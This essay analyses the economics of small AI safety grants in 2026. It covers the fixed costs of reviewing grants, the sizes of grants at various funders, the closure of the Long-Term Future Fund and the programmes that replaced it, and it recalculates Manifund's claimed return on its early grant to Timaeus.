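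The cost per grant also depends on how many applications a funder turns down. If reviewing an application costs r, the funder accepts a share p of applications, and setting up each grant costs s, then the cost per grant is r/p + s. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the grant programme the writer Scott Alexander runs through his blog funded 42 of 654 applications, which is nearly 16 reviews per grant. At $100 a review, that comes to about $1,560 per grant, not including setup costs.

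The economist Tyler Cowen thinks these costs bias philanthropy as a whole. In Marginal Revolution's *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures* (2018), he argued that because processing a request has a fixed cost, very small proposals are not worth approving or are never submitted. He also blamed the layers of approval in large foundations, where each additional person can veto a proposal and few advance their careers by backing a risky one. His remedy was Emergent Ventures, a programme in which he alone decides, consulting others when he wants to. Cowen thought that at least 2% of philanthropy should work this way and that almost none did.

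Emergent Ventures has since supported more than a thousand people. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cowen as putting its overhead at typically 2%, or 5% where banking is difficult, alongside a figure of 0% for ACX Grants. These figures leave out donated time. When Cowen began, he took no pay, and nobody charged the programme for his hours or his assistant's. Removing layers of approval makes a grant cheaper, but somebody still has to read the proposals.

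### The break-even rule

Let c be the fixed cost of a grant and G its size. As before, v is the value per dollar at the recipient and b is the funder's bar. The grant uses up G + c of the funder's money and does vG of good. If the funder spent the same money at its bar, it would do b(G + c) of good. The grant is therefore worth making only if vG is at least b(G + c), which means that

v/b ≥ 1 + c/G.

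To justify its fixed cost c, a grant of size G must do 1 + c/G times as much good per dollar granted as the funder's bar requires. The table uses two fixed costs: $3,000, which is close to the estimates from EA Funds, and $15,000, which would pay for a thorough investigation of 100 staff hours at $150 an hour.

| Size of grant | Needed if the fixed cost is $3,000 | Needed if the fixed cost is $15,000 |
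|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.6 times the bar | 4 times the bar |
| $50,000 | 1.06 times | 1.3 times |
| $500,000 | 1.006 times | 1.03 times |

With the lower fixed cost of $3,000, a $50,000 grant is nearly as efficient as a $500,000 one, but a $5,000 grant has to be 60% better than the bar. With the higher fixed cost, the $5,000 grant has to be four times as good as the bar. Cowen linked this effect to the Alchian–Allen theorem in economics, under which adding the same charge to a cheap and an expensive version of a product makes the expensive one relatively cheaper. A $50,000 grant costs ten times as much as a $5,000 grant before overhead, but 6.6 times as much after adding $3,000 of overhead to each.

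The rule applies when a funder is deciding whether to look at a proposal. Once the funder has paid for an investigation, that money is gone, and it should fund anything that beats the bar by enough to cover the remaining paperwork. It therefore needs to estimate what a review is worth before starting one. In the earlier screening example, one applicant in ten would do 5 times as much good per dollar as the bar. If each applicant wanted $5,000, a reviewer who could reliably pick out the strong ones would gain 4 × $5,000 = $20,000 of value for each, measured in dollars spent at the bar. That averages $2,000 per application, enough to pay for 13 hours of review at $150 an hour. If only one applicant in a hundred were that strong, a review would be worth just $200.

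On these assumptions, a funder with plenty of staff should read small applications from a promising pool. But Coefficient is short of staff rather than money, so this conclusion may not apply to it.

### When hours are scarcer than money

Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion in 2026 and has about 75 AI safety staff, which works out to roughly $13 million per person, or $6,700 per hour in a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, someone who spends ten hours on a $5,000 grant could have moved $67,000 in the same time, so hardly any small grant could justify the hours.

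But this average greatly overstates what one more hour is worth. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution made up about 16% of the expected total, though it surely didn't take 16% of everyone's time, which would be 12 people working for a year. Staff who lost an hour would drop their least valuable task, not a grant like that one. And if Coefficient doesn't make a grant this week, it can spend the money later, so the only loss is the extra good the grant would have done compared with one that just meets the bar, plus any harm from the delay. An hour that moves $6,700 to a project 20% better than the bar adds about $1,300 of value. Only 43 of those 75 people work on the AI teams, and a former grantmaker there guessed that a third of their own time went to things other than making grants.

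A better measure is the extra value that a grant produces per hour of work, (v − b)G/h, where h is the number of hours it needs. Setting the bar at 1, here are three invented grants:

| Grant | Value compared with the bar | Hours | Extra value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 times | 5 | $4,000 |
| $500,000 | 2 times | 60 | $8,300 |
| $2 million | 1.2 times | 100 | $4,000 |

A busy grantmaker should take the $500,000 grant first. The $5,000 grant is far better per dollar than the other two, but per hour of staff time it only ties with a $2 million grant that barely beats the funder's bar. A funder can therefore use its staff sensibly and still turn down the best grant per dollar. An individual donor, who has little money and usually some free evenings, should rank the three by value per dollar and choose the $5,000 grant.

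Limited staff time is a stronger explanation than paperwork costs for why the largest funder passes over small grants. It also fits Coefficient's decision, by spring 2026, to pause its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects. But a funder with few staff can still make small grants. Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, to give about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time person. By November, the fund had made 28 grants through Manifund, only one of its channels, averaging about $99,000 each.

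### How large the grants are

Manifund's digest lists totals and grant counts for several funders, which is enough to calculate each one's mean grant. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. BlueDot Impact trains people in AI safety.

| Funder | Period | Total | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409m | 232 | $1.8m |
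| Coefficient Giving | 2026 so far | $287m | 88 | $3.3m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34m | 88 | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 main round | $63m | 115 | $549,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10m | 27 | $370,000 |
| BlueDot, career transition grants | To November 2026 | $5.7m | 95 | $59,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2025 | $1.2m | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | 2026 to November | $7.1m | 167 | $42,000 |
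| BlueDot, rapid grants | To November 2026 | $3.5m | 1,181 | $3,000 |

The mean grant at Coefficient is about a thousand times the size of a BlueDot rapid grant. The 2026 mean is too low because the public database omits some of Coefficient's largest grants. Including its grant to Resolution would raise the mean to about $5 million. But the mean is a poor guide to the size of a funder's smallest grants, because a few very large grants raise it.

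Few funders state a strict minimum. Macroscopic's grants range from $100,000 to $15 million. Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million, with most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Grants in Coefficient's call for people to found new AI safety organisations start at $200,000. The new Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

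Coefficient has made grants below $12,000, the figure Manifund gives as the lower end of Coefficient's range. Good Ventures lists six prizes of $2,500 or $5,000, totaling $20,000, that Coefficient recommended for the winners of the AI safety category in a student-style programming contest hosted by Berkeley RDI. Coefficient also gave the $5,000 to Leech's Shallow Review. In both cases other people had already done much of the checking, since the contest had picked its winners and readers had judged the survey's first edition.

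Coefficient Giving's practical minimum grant size comes from the way it finds recipients. An investigator who searches for projects is unlikely to come across someone who needs $5,000. Applications can take little work to review when a funder standardises them. Coefficient's *Career development and transition funding* programme asked individuals for two statements of at most 250 words, a half-page budget, a short CV and a few answers on a form. In September 2026 Coefficient handed that programme to BlueDot.

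Large funders also pay for small grants indirectly. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for its general work, which includes training as well as grants. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200. Coefficient had to investigate only BlueDot, which bore the fixed costs of making the individual grants. A donor who wants to fill a gap in small grants therefore needs to check whether an intermediary like this already covers it.

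### Small grants can be cheap to review

Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), *EA Infrastructure Fund*, reports on grants made by a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund. In December 2021, a reader responded to the report by suggesting that EA Funds stop making grants below $5,000, or approve them by category with a yes or no, to save its managers' time. Michael Aird, a co-author of the report and then a guest manager at the fund, disagreed.

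Aird argued that small projects often take little time to evaluate. He guessed that managers moved only moderately fewer dollars per hour on small grants than on large ones. Some projects need only $1,000 to $5,000, and he expected the good a grant did to rise only moderately with its size. He also thought a small grant could let people test whether they suited work they might otherwise never start. He noted that well-off friends could pay for some of these projects but would miss many people who deserved support.

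One grant in the report shows how light a review can be. Someone who worked half-time on community building had broken their laptop, and the fund gave them $3,900 for a new one and a monitor after a manager talked to them. When readers questioned the price, Aird replied that even ten such grants would be only about 2% of the $1.7 million in that round. Checking the cost of each laptop would hardly improve the fund's results.

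Aird knew the work first-hand, but he was comparing grants at a fund whose average grant was about $40,000. A manager there who turned down a $5,000 request might have spent the time on a $50,000 one instead. At Coefficient, the largest funder, the alternative might be a $5 million grant, so his argument supports small grants from small funds more than from Coefficient.

The same report describes small grants that the fund made to learn whether larger ones were worthwhile. The fund gave $5,000 for a short documentary and, about a month later, $25,000 towards a proposed $80,000 series, so that the managers could judge the series from its early stages. It gave another applicant $10,000, half of it for legal fees, to help decide whether to go ahead with a new organisation that would need more than $100,000.

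The break-even rule undervalues grants like these because it counts only their direct benefits. Suppose a $10,000 trial has a 10% chance of revealing a $200,000 project that is twice as good as the bar and that nobody would otherwise have found. The expected gain is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000. That covers the trial and a fixed cost of $3,000 even if the trial achieves nothing else, but it would not cover a fixed cost of $15,000. Funders can save on processing by asking applicants to combine several steps into one larger request, but they then lose the chance to stop after the first step.

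### The donor's own fixed costs

A donor giving alone avoids write-ups, committees and most legal work, but still has to read a proposal, talk to the person and send the money. If that takes 5 hours and the donor values an hour at $100, the fixed cost is $500, so a $5,000 grant has to be 1.1 times as good as the bar. A foundation with a fixed cost of $15,000 would need the same grant to be 4 times as good, so the donor can usefully fund grants that fall between 1.1 and 4 times the bar. For a $50,000 grant, that range narrows to 1.01 to 1.3, and for $500,000 it almost disappears. Compared with an efficient small fund whose fixed cost is $3,000, the donor's range for a $5,000 grant is only 1.1 to 1.6.

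Five hours is realistic for a donor who already knows the applicant, because they did most of the investigation over years of working together. A stranger might need 30 hours to reach the same confidence. At $100 an hour that costs $3,000, which is no cheaper than the small fund, and the stranger is probably less practised. If they also have to read many proposals to find a good one, their costs rise as a foundation's do. Even with evaluators to help, ACX Grants couldn't assess some ideas deeply enough and turned them down, although Alexander thought they were great.

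Donors without contacts can save effort by starting with projects that others have reviewed. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project under Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the round funded 33 projects at an average of about $30,000 each, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. A donor who starts with those has far less to read, but still has to find out why the round left them out and whether someone else has funded them since.

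## Who pays independent researchers and new projects now?

Many people who need a small grant are independent researchers, who work on AI safety without an employer and usually live on grants lasting a few months to a year. Others are starting projects that have no track record. For most of the past decade, the best-known place for both groups to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund. By the time it closed in August 2026, several other programmes, some with far more money, had begun taking applications from anyone.

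### What the money is for

The smallest grants pay for compute, the computer time needed to train or test AI models. BlueDot Impact began its Rapid Grants with these. It reported that its first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and that most paid for compute or access to commercial models. At that stage it typically refused to pay for people's time or laptops, according to its *rapid grants for bluedot projects*.

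Living costs are usually the largest item in a longer grant. For example, a hypothetical researcher who spends $4,000 a month would need $24,000 to work on one question for six months, plus perhaps $2,000 for compute and $2,000 to attend a conference. Actual sums can be much higher. Nanda's Manifund grant was $11,000 for a single month's research, and BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, which support people moving full time into AI safety or biosecurity, average about $63,000. Under the conditions in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients cannot combine the grant with a job, even a part-time one. They send weekly updates and return any remaining money if they find a full-time job. Because the grant isn't a salary, they also have to handle their own taxes.

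A founder needs money for a pilot and then for a first employee. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. BlueDot's Seed Grants cover the first 6 to 12 months of a new project and average about $79,000, which might pay for one salary and some running costs.

Because these grants are short, recipients have to start looking for the next one early. If the next funder takes two weeks to decide, someone on a six-month grant can apply with more than five months of results. If the funder takes three months, they have to apply halfway through, when they may have little to show, or wait until the end and go unpaid. At $4,000 a month, a three-month wait costs $12,000, which many people early in their careers don't have saved. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, since "people need to eat and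 keep the lights on". Someone who has signed an employment contract is unlikely to come back when a grant arrives two months later.

### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. In the second half of 2021 it gave $2.08 million to 34 recipients, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*. It accepted 54% of the applications it didn't reject at first sight, and it referred two more grants, worth $110,000, to private donors.

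Through 2024 the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, totaling $1.2 million. The fund's public database omits about 120 grants, so a donor can't rule out that someone has already received one by checking there.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), noting that other managers might not agree with every point. One reason was that other funders had set up high-volume programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding. The managers also had other work that seemed more useful to them.

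Parikh also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main thing preventing donors from spending billions well. He thought the field had a greater shortage of people who notice important ideas that others underrate, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become such a person. The fund had mainly relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. But he acknowledged that processing many small grants goes much better with dedicated staff, which a fund of part-timers lacks.

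The last reason was friction over unusual grants, such as those to individuals. Most of the fund's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those Parikh was most excited about took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Over time, Parikh found that CEA's constraints were shaping what he was willing to consider. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA but did not want to make it himself.

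Parikh's account matters to individual donors because he ran a fund designed for small and unusual grants, and even there some of the most promising grants were among the hardest to make. Donors spending their own money have no parent charity to protect. His reasons don't fully explain the fund's decline, though, because he didn't say why its giving had already fallen by more than three quarters in 2025.

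The fund closed with about $3.7 million. Its managers are directing about $2.8 million to existing applicants and longtermist projects. The other $0.9 million went to the fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin heads full-time.

### Programmes that take applications

The table gives BlueDot's totals for late November 2026 and Manifund's figures for the other programmes, mostly as of 1 November.

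| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decide | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | $4.3m in 1,359 grants |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | $5.3m in 84 grants |
| BlueDot, Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | $1.5m in 19 grants |
| BlueDot, Media Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | $0.8m in 11 grants |
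| Transformative AI Fund | Typically under $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present | No public grants yet |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed range | About 2 months, with monthly rounds planned | About $45m expected in its first round |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days, as a target | €50m over three to seven years |
| Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week | $140,000 in 5 grants by late September |
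| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | Round closed in July | $1m in 33 grants |

BlueDot has made by far the most grants. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,473 grants worth $11.9 million across the four programmes, nearly all of it from 2026. That is more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years, for about a third of the money. Some of BlueDot's grants went to biosecurity.

Rapid Grants were originally only for people taking or teaching a BlueDot course. Anyone can now apply, and the application takes about 15 minutes. Course participants and people already active in the field are still more likely to get a grant, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. The grants now cover living costs, travel and events as well as compute. Those made in the first three weeks of November averaged about $4,500, up from about $3,000 before.

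BlueDot's Career Transition Grants began in May 2026. BlueDot has since taken over a similar programme from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That programme gave $6.7 million to individuals between 2022 and 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *support for career development and transitions*. BlueDot gave $5.3 million for career transitions in about half a year. Its decisions took about two weeks on average, while Coefficient Giving aimed for six. People can qualify even if they could make the move without BlueDot's money. BlueDot asks what the grant would change, such as whether they could start sooner or attempt something more ambitious.

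The Transformative AI Fund comes closest to the old fund's purpose. It takes applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects, and EA Funds says it wants to find projects that no funder would have thought to ask for. Its starting $0.9 million would pay for only about 21 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size. The new fund is raising more and has promised a first report on its grants before the end of 2026.

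Oliver Habryka, one of the old fund's managers, started Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a platform where several funders share applications and evaluations. Evaluators rank the projects they would support, and funders decide how far to follow each evaluator. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one would pay up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest.

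Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons without a legal entity. If their work counts as charitable, Lightcone acts as their fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives money on their behalf and pays it out. The application has four required parts, and Lightcone has imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai so applicants don't have to rewrite them.

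When Habryka announced the program, the main complaint was that it would be slow. One reader calculated that some applicants would wait five months, because rounds would run every three months and applications would close two months before each decision. Habryka replied that the average wait would be closer to two months and that he hoped to switch to monthly rounds. Direct grantors can also pay an applicant immediately from a budget that a funder has given them, and Lightcone then repays that budget from whatever the next round awards the project. Habryka wants most successful applicants to eventually get some money this way within one or two weeks, but he expected few such grants in the first round.

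The first round grew from a planned $15 million to $25 million to about $45 million. Lightcone had not published a list of recipients by 1 November, so it is hard to tell how much went to small projects. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, has announced an award of $275,000, which is not small.

The newest funder is the GTR AI Safety Fund. The German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it in September (*Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit*, 2026), which works out to roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. His Berlin foundation, Global Technology Risk, runs the fund with four people. The fund supports people at any career stage in any country and asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages.

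Smaller and more specialised funders also support this work. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has since paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. The Falcon Fund, which a regrantor runs through Manifund, decides in about a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 people who can each approve fast "speculation grants" from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Their combined budget is about $20 million, five times what it was when the programme started.

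Some new money is closed to independent researchers. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced $5 million for safety research in September, but pays only institutions in the United States and Britain. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowships.

### How many good applicants go without

The grantmaking.ai round gives some idea of the demand for small grants. The organisers screened out 143 applications and funded 7.5% of the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% by a similar measure in late 2021. Individuals could apply to the grantmaking.ai round without a legal entity, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. The reviewers were Leech, Kidd and the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*.

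The comparison doesn't prove that money has become scarcer, because a public round with a deadline attracts people who would never have approached the old fund, and AI tools have made applications easier to write. Astral Codex Ten funded a similar share, 6%, in a round open to many causes. The reviewers' endorsements are a better guide to unmet need. Funding the 58 endorsed projects that the round left out would have cost about $1.8 million at its average grant size.

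That is small compared with Lightcone's $45 million, and Lightcone has imported many of the same applications. Some of the 58 may have received money since October. The organisers of grantmaking.ai had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by November they had not announced a second round.

### Todd's argument for small donors, two years on

In 2024 Todd argued that Coefficient was so large and short of staff that it could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and grants that had to be made quickly. Individual donors could find these opportunities and pass the successful ones to Coefficient to expand.

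This is still true of Coefficient, and more so since it ended its main programme for individuals. But Todd's conclusion for donors is weaker than it was. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund was giving such people $5 million to $6 million a year. BlueDot alone has given about twice that in 2026, and Lightcone, GTR and Manifund have added to it.

A friend who needs $3,000 of compute for an experiment can apply to BlueDot in 15 minutes and will probably have an answer within a week. If BlueDot would have approved the request, a donor who pays instead mostly saves BlueDot $3,000, which is funging again with a smaller funder. A donor who hears of a request under $20,000 should therefore first ask whether the person has applied to BlueDot's Rapid Grants and, if BlueDot refused, find out why.

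This supply of small grants could shrink as quickly as it grew. BlueDot depends heavily on Coefficient, whose 2025 grant is more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. The Long-Term Future Fund went from at least 100 grants a year to 20 within twelve months, and nothing replaced it until BlueDot began giving at scale in 2026.

### People outside the main networks

Open applications help people whom no grantmaker has met, and there seem to be many of them. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for programmes that help people into high-impact careers, its staff estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40. They received almost 500. Many of the strongest came from organisations well outside the effective altruism network, including several the staff had never heard of. The call covered careers in general, and the applicants were organisations, so it is only indirect evidence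 about AI safety researchers. But it shows that a well-informed funder can badly underestimate how many applicants it is missing.

Where people live can rule them out completely. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Habryka wrote that in his experience, getting money to Russia or India was close to impossible. A reader in India replied that India's law on foreign contributions exempts payment for services in the ordinary course of someone's work. A funder might therefore be able to hire a researcher under contract instead of making a grant. Habryka thought this was a fair point and said he would look into it.

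A foreign donor faces the same law and should get advice before trying this. It is simpler for someone living in India, because the law applies to foreign money. Todd described a similar situation in China, where some projects can accept donations only from Chinese citizens. A donor in Bengaluru with $3,000 may be able to support a researcher whom BlueDot cannot pay, as much because of where the donor lives as because of whom they know.

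### The second year

Most of the new funding is for people and projects that are just starting. BlueDot's career grants pay for a defined transition, after which BlueDot hopes the person will have a job or a lasting independent role. Its Seed Grants last at most a year. The Transformative AI Fund also concentrates on early-stage work. GTR says it can support an organisation over several years, but it has only just started. An independent researcher who has done good work for a year and wants to continue alone can apply to Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank them against organisations.

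A second year might cost $60,000, more than most individual donors can give to one person, but covering the wait for a decision is cheaper. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of winning a $60,000 grant and needs $8,000 to last two months until the answer. Without the $8,000, there is a 50% chance that they take another job. If their work would do twice as much good per dollar as a grant that just meets the funder's bar, the loss would be worth $60,000, because the funder would spend the money on such a grant instead. The $8,000 prevents that loss with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so it is worth $15,000, plus whatever the researcher achieves in the two months.

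If the work would be only 1.2 times as good as the bar, the same calculation gives $3,000, which doesn't cover the cost unless the two months are productive in themselves. The donor therefore needs a good idea of the work's quality and how likely the person is to leave. A friend may know both, since people are often more candid with friends than with funders about how long their savings will last.

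### Between a first grant and a large funder

New organisations face a similar problem on a larger scale. BlueDot's Seed Grants go up to $200,000. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders launched in September 2026, offers new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and Coefficient has published a list of those it wants. Although the two ranges meet, three people who have spent an $80,000 seed grant and need $150,000 to continue for a year may be too established for Seed Grants and need too little for Tailwind.

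Their other options are limited. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited ones. A grant of $150,000 would use a sixth of the Transformative AI Fund's starting money. BlueDot offers to introduce seed recipients to Coefficient and Longview, which may be the best help available. Lightcone could fill much of the gap if its rounds stay this size. An individual with $10,000 can't fill the gap but can pay for the month in which the group writes its applications.

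### Unpopular work

Some projects struggle to raise money because funders dislike the work or fear being associated with it. Todd estimated in 2024 that organisations in categories Good Ventures had stopped funding could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant in one Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

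That has probably eased. Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where other people recommend the grants. Lightcone's evaluators include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are far more pessimistic about current alignment methods than most of the field. No funder there can veto what another wants to support.

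But the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund showed that a recommendation doesn't guarantee payment. The company that runs the round declined to process some grants that its own evaluators had recommended, saying it doesn't want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and a backlash. In October the fund also publicly withdrew a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". The decision wasn't about the research, but it left Wentworth without the expected money.

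An individual can support such work if they judge it good, since they answer to nobody else. They should also consider whether the objection is sound. A funder that avoids a campaign because it could harm the public debate may be right about the harm.

### Researchers or organisations?

People disagree about whether any of this money should go to independent researchers. EA Funds says the field lacks organisations. It says many courses, fellowships and research programmes already find and train people, but there is much less help for anyone starting an organisation. Project Tailwind suggests that Coefficient, the largest funder, also sees a shortage of organisations.

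This argument depends largely on the money that AI company staff may soon give away. At BlueDot's average of $63,000, career grants for a thousand people would total $63 million, well under half of what Coefficient gave Resolution alone. Independent researchers cannot use billions, but organisations that hire people and run large projects might. EA Funds adds that funders should start now because organisations take years to build.

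Others think people are scarcer. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, a description of a planned career programme, argues that the main shortage is of the right people willing to "go all-in", and that ideas and funding matter less. Lisa Beckers, who manages the GTR foundation, has called for more people to work on AI safety and more independent money to support them. Each of these funders has reason to favour its own answer. BlueDot trains people, and EA Funds was raising money for a fund that backs new organisations.

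The disagreement is smaller for someone giving $10,000, because a grantee's ability to absorb large sums matters mainly to donors with something like $100 million. EA Funds itself argues that the number of founders depends partly on how risky it is to try, and most of the organisations it wants will begin with one or two people and a small grant. Both sides would support a capable person's first six months. They differ over someone who wants to stay independent for a second or third year, when an organisation could offer that person colleagues, supervision and a steady salary.

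A donor considering a grant to an independent researcher needs to know why that person is working alone. They may have a research question that no existing group wants to pursue. There may be too few organisations to hire everyone who is good enough, in which case a grant keeps them in the field until more exist. Or several organisations may have turned them down for good reasons. The proposal could look the same in each case, and a former colleague is more likely than a stranger to know which reason applies.

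## Have small early grants paid off?

Backing people before they have a track record makes sense only if enough of them go on to do valuable work, which donors can check only years later. Manifund has run its regranting programme since 2023 and has published more than most AI safety funders about how its early grants turned out. It wrote up the best of them in 2026, while raising money for another year of the programme.

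### Manifund's best grants

| Recipient | Grant | Earlier outside funders | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None | Joined Resolution, which got $160m from Coefficient Giving |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | None named | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2m |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None | Four other funders gave money |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | None named | Leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
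| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | None named | Became a standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | None | Grew to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2m | Grew from eight people to about forty |

Timaeus began as a six-month project to test whether its approach to studying AI models was viable. Hubinger, one of the four regrantors who paid for it, had mentored the founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $455,000 a few months later, and Coefficient gave $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 the team joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to form Resolution.

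The grant to Long paid for five weeks of his research on AI consciousness, time he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. About a year later he founded Eleos AI, which later received funding from Macroscopic and Longview, among others. Eleos carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model, Claude Opus 4. In his final report to Manifund, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He had been unsure whether to ask anyone for money, so this is one of the likelier cases of a grant changing what someone did. But with his contacts, he might have founded the same organisation after a few months in a job.

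Neuronpedia started as a game and became a public tool for looking inside AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Bloom had been working independently for six months when a separate grant paid for six more. He used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and to collaborate with DeepMind.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year, and its founder, Jordan Schneider, supported himself partly through consulting. Becker argued at the time that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient have since funded ChinaTalk.

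The two largest grants look less like the gifts an individual might make. The WMDP grant paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions that test whether a model knows how to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, already had $2 million, so the regrantors supplied about a seventh of its early money. Manifund admits that this makes the Apollo grant less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo raised about $20 million as a company in 2026.

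Apollo and WMDP received $525,000 of the $741,000 that went to these seven recipients. The grants to Long, Neuronpedia, Bloom and ChinaTalk, which totaled $72,700, are better evidence for someone giving a few thousand dollars at a time, although Manifund chose them as examples because they went well.

### The claim of a 53-fold return

Manifund singles out Timaeus as possibly the best AI safety grant of 2023. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the argument is that charity should work more like startup investing, where people who spot a good company early end up with more money to invest. The calculation treats Timaeus as a company whose donors had bought shares:

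- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including the regrantors' $143,000.
- Resolution received $160 million in 2026. Roughly half its founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million.
- Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of about 53 times.
- Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

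The calculation assumes that donors buy the same fraction, s, of the organisation each year. The 2023 donors then valued Timaeus at $599,700/s and the 2026 donors at $32 million/s, so the ratio is 53 whatever the value of s.

But a company that sells new shares dilutes the old ones, and Manifund doesn't account for this. If each year's donors buy a fraction s of the company, the 2023 donors would keep (1 − s)³ of their original stake after three more years of fundraising. If s is 20%, they keep 0.8³, or 51%, and their return falls to 27 times.

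Of the $160 million, $52 million is also uncertain. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base, with the rest depending on hiring success and computing needs. The table recalculates the return under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Manifund's own figures) | 53 times | $7.6m |
| Count only the $108m base | 36 times | $5.2m |
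| Credit Timaeus with 10% of Resolution | 27 times | $3.8m |
| Credit Timaeus with 50% of Resolution | 133 times | $19.1m |
| Allow for dilution of 20% a year | 27 times | $3.9m |
| Count only the base and allow for dilution | 18 times | $2.6m |

The share credited to Timaeus matters most, and it is a matter of judgment. Manifund uses 20%, which it calls conservative. It lowered the figure from half in case Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute, deserves much of the credit. Coefficient Giving, the funder, describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving.

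A bigger problem is that the calculation measures how much money an organisation later received, not how much good it did. Investors value a company by the profits they expect to collect from it, but a grant is a cost. Resolution plans to pay salaries well above nonprofit norms and buy large amounts of computing power, so part of the $160 million reflects how expensive its approach is. Part also reflects growth in funding for the field. Coefficient expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, so an organisation that kept the same share of that money would see its funding from Coefficient grow about sixfold.

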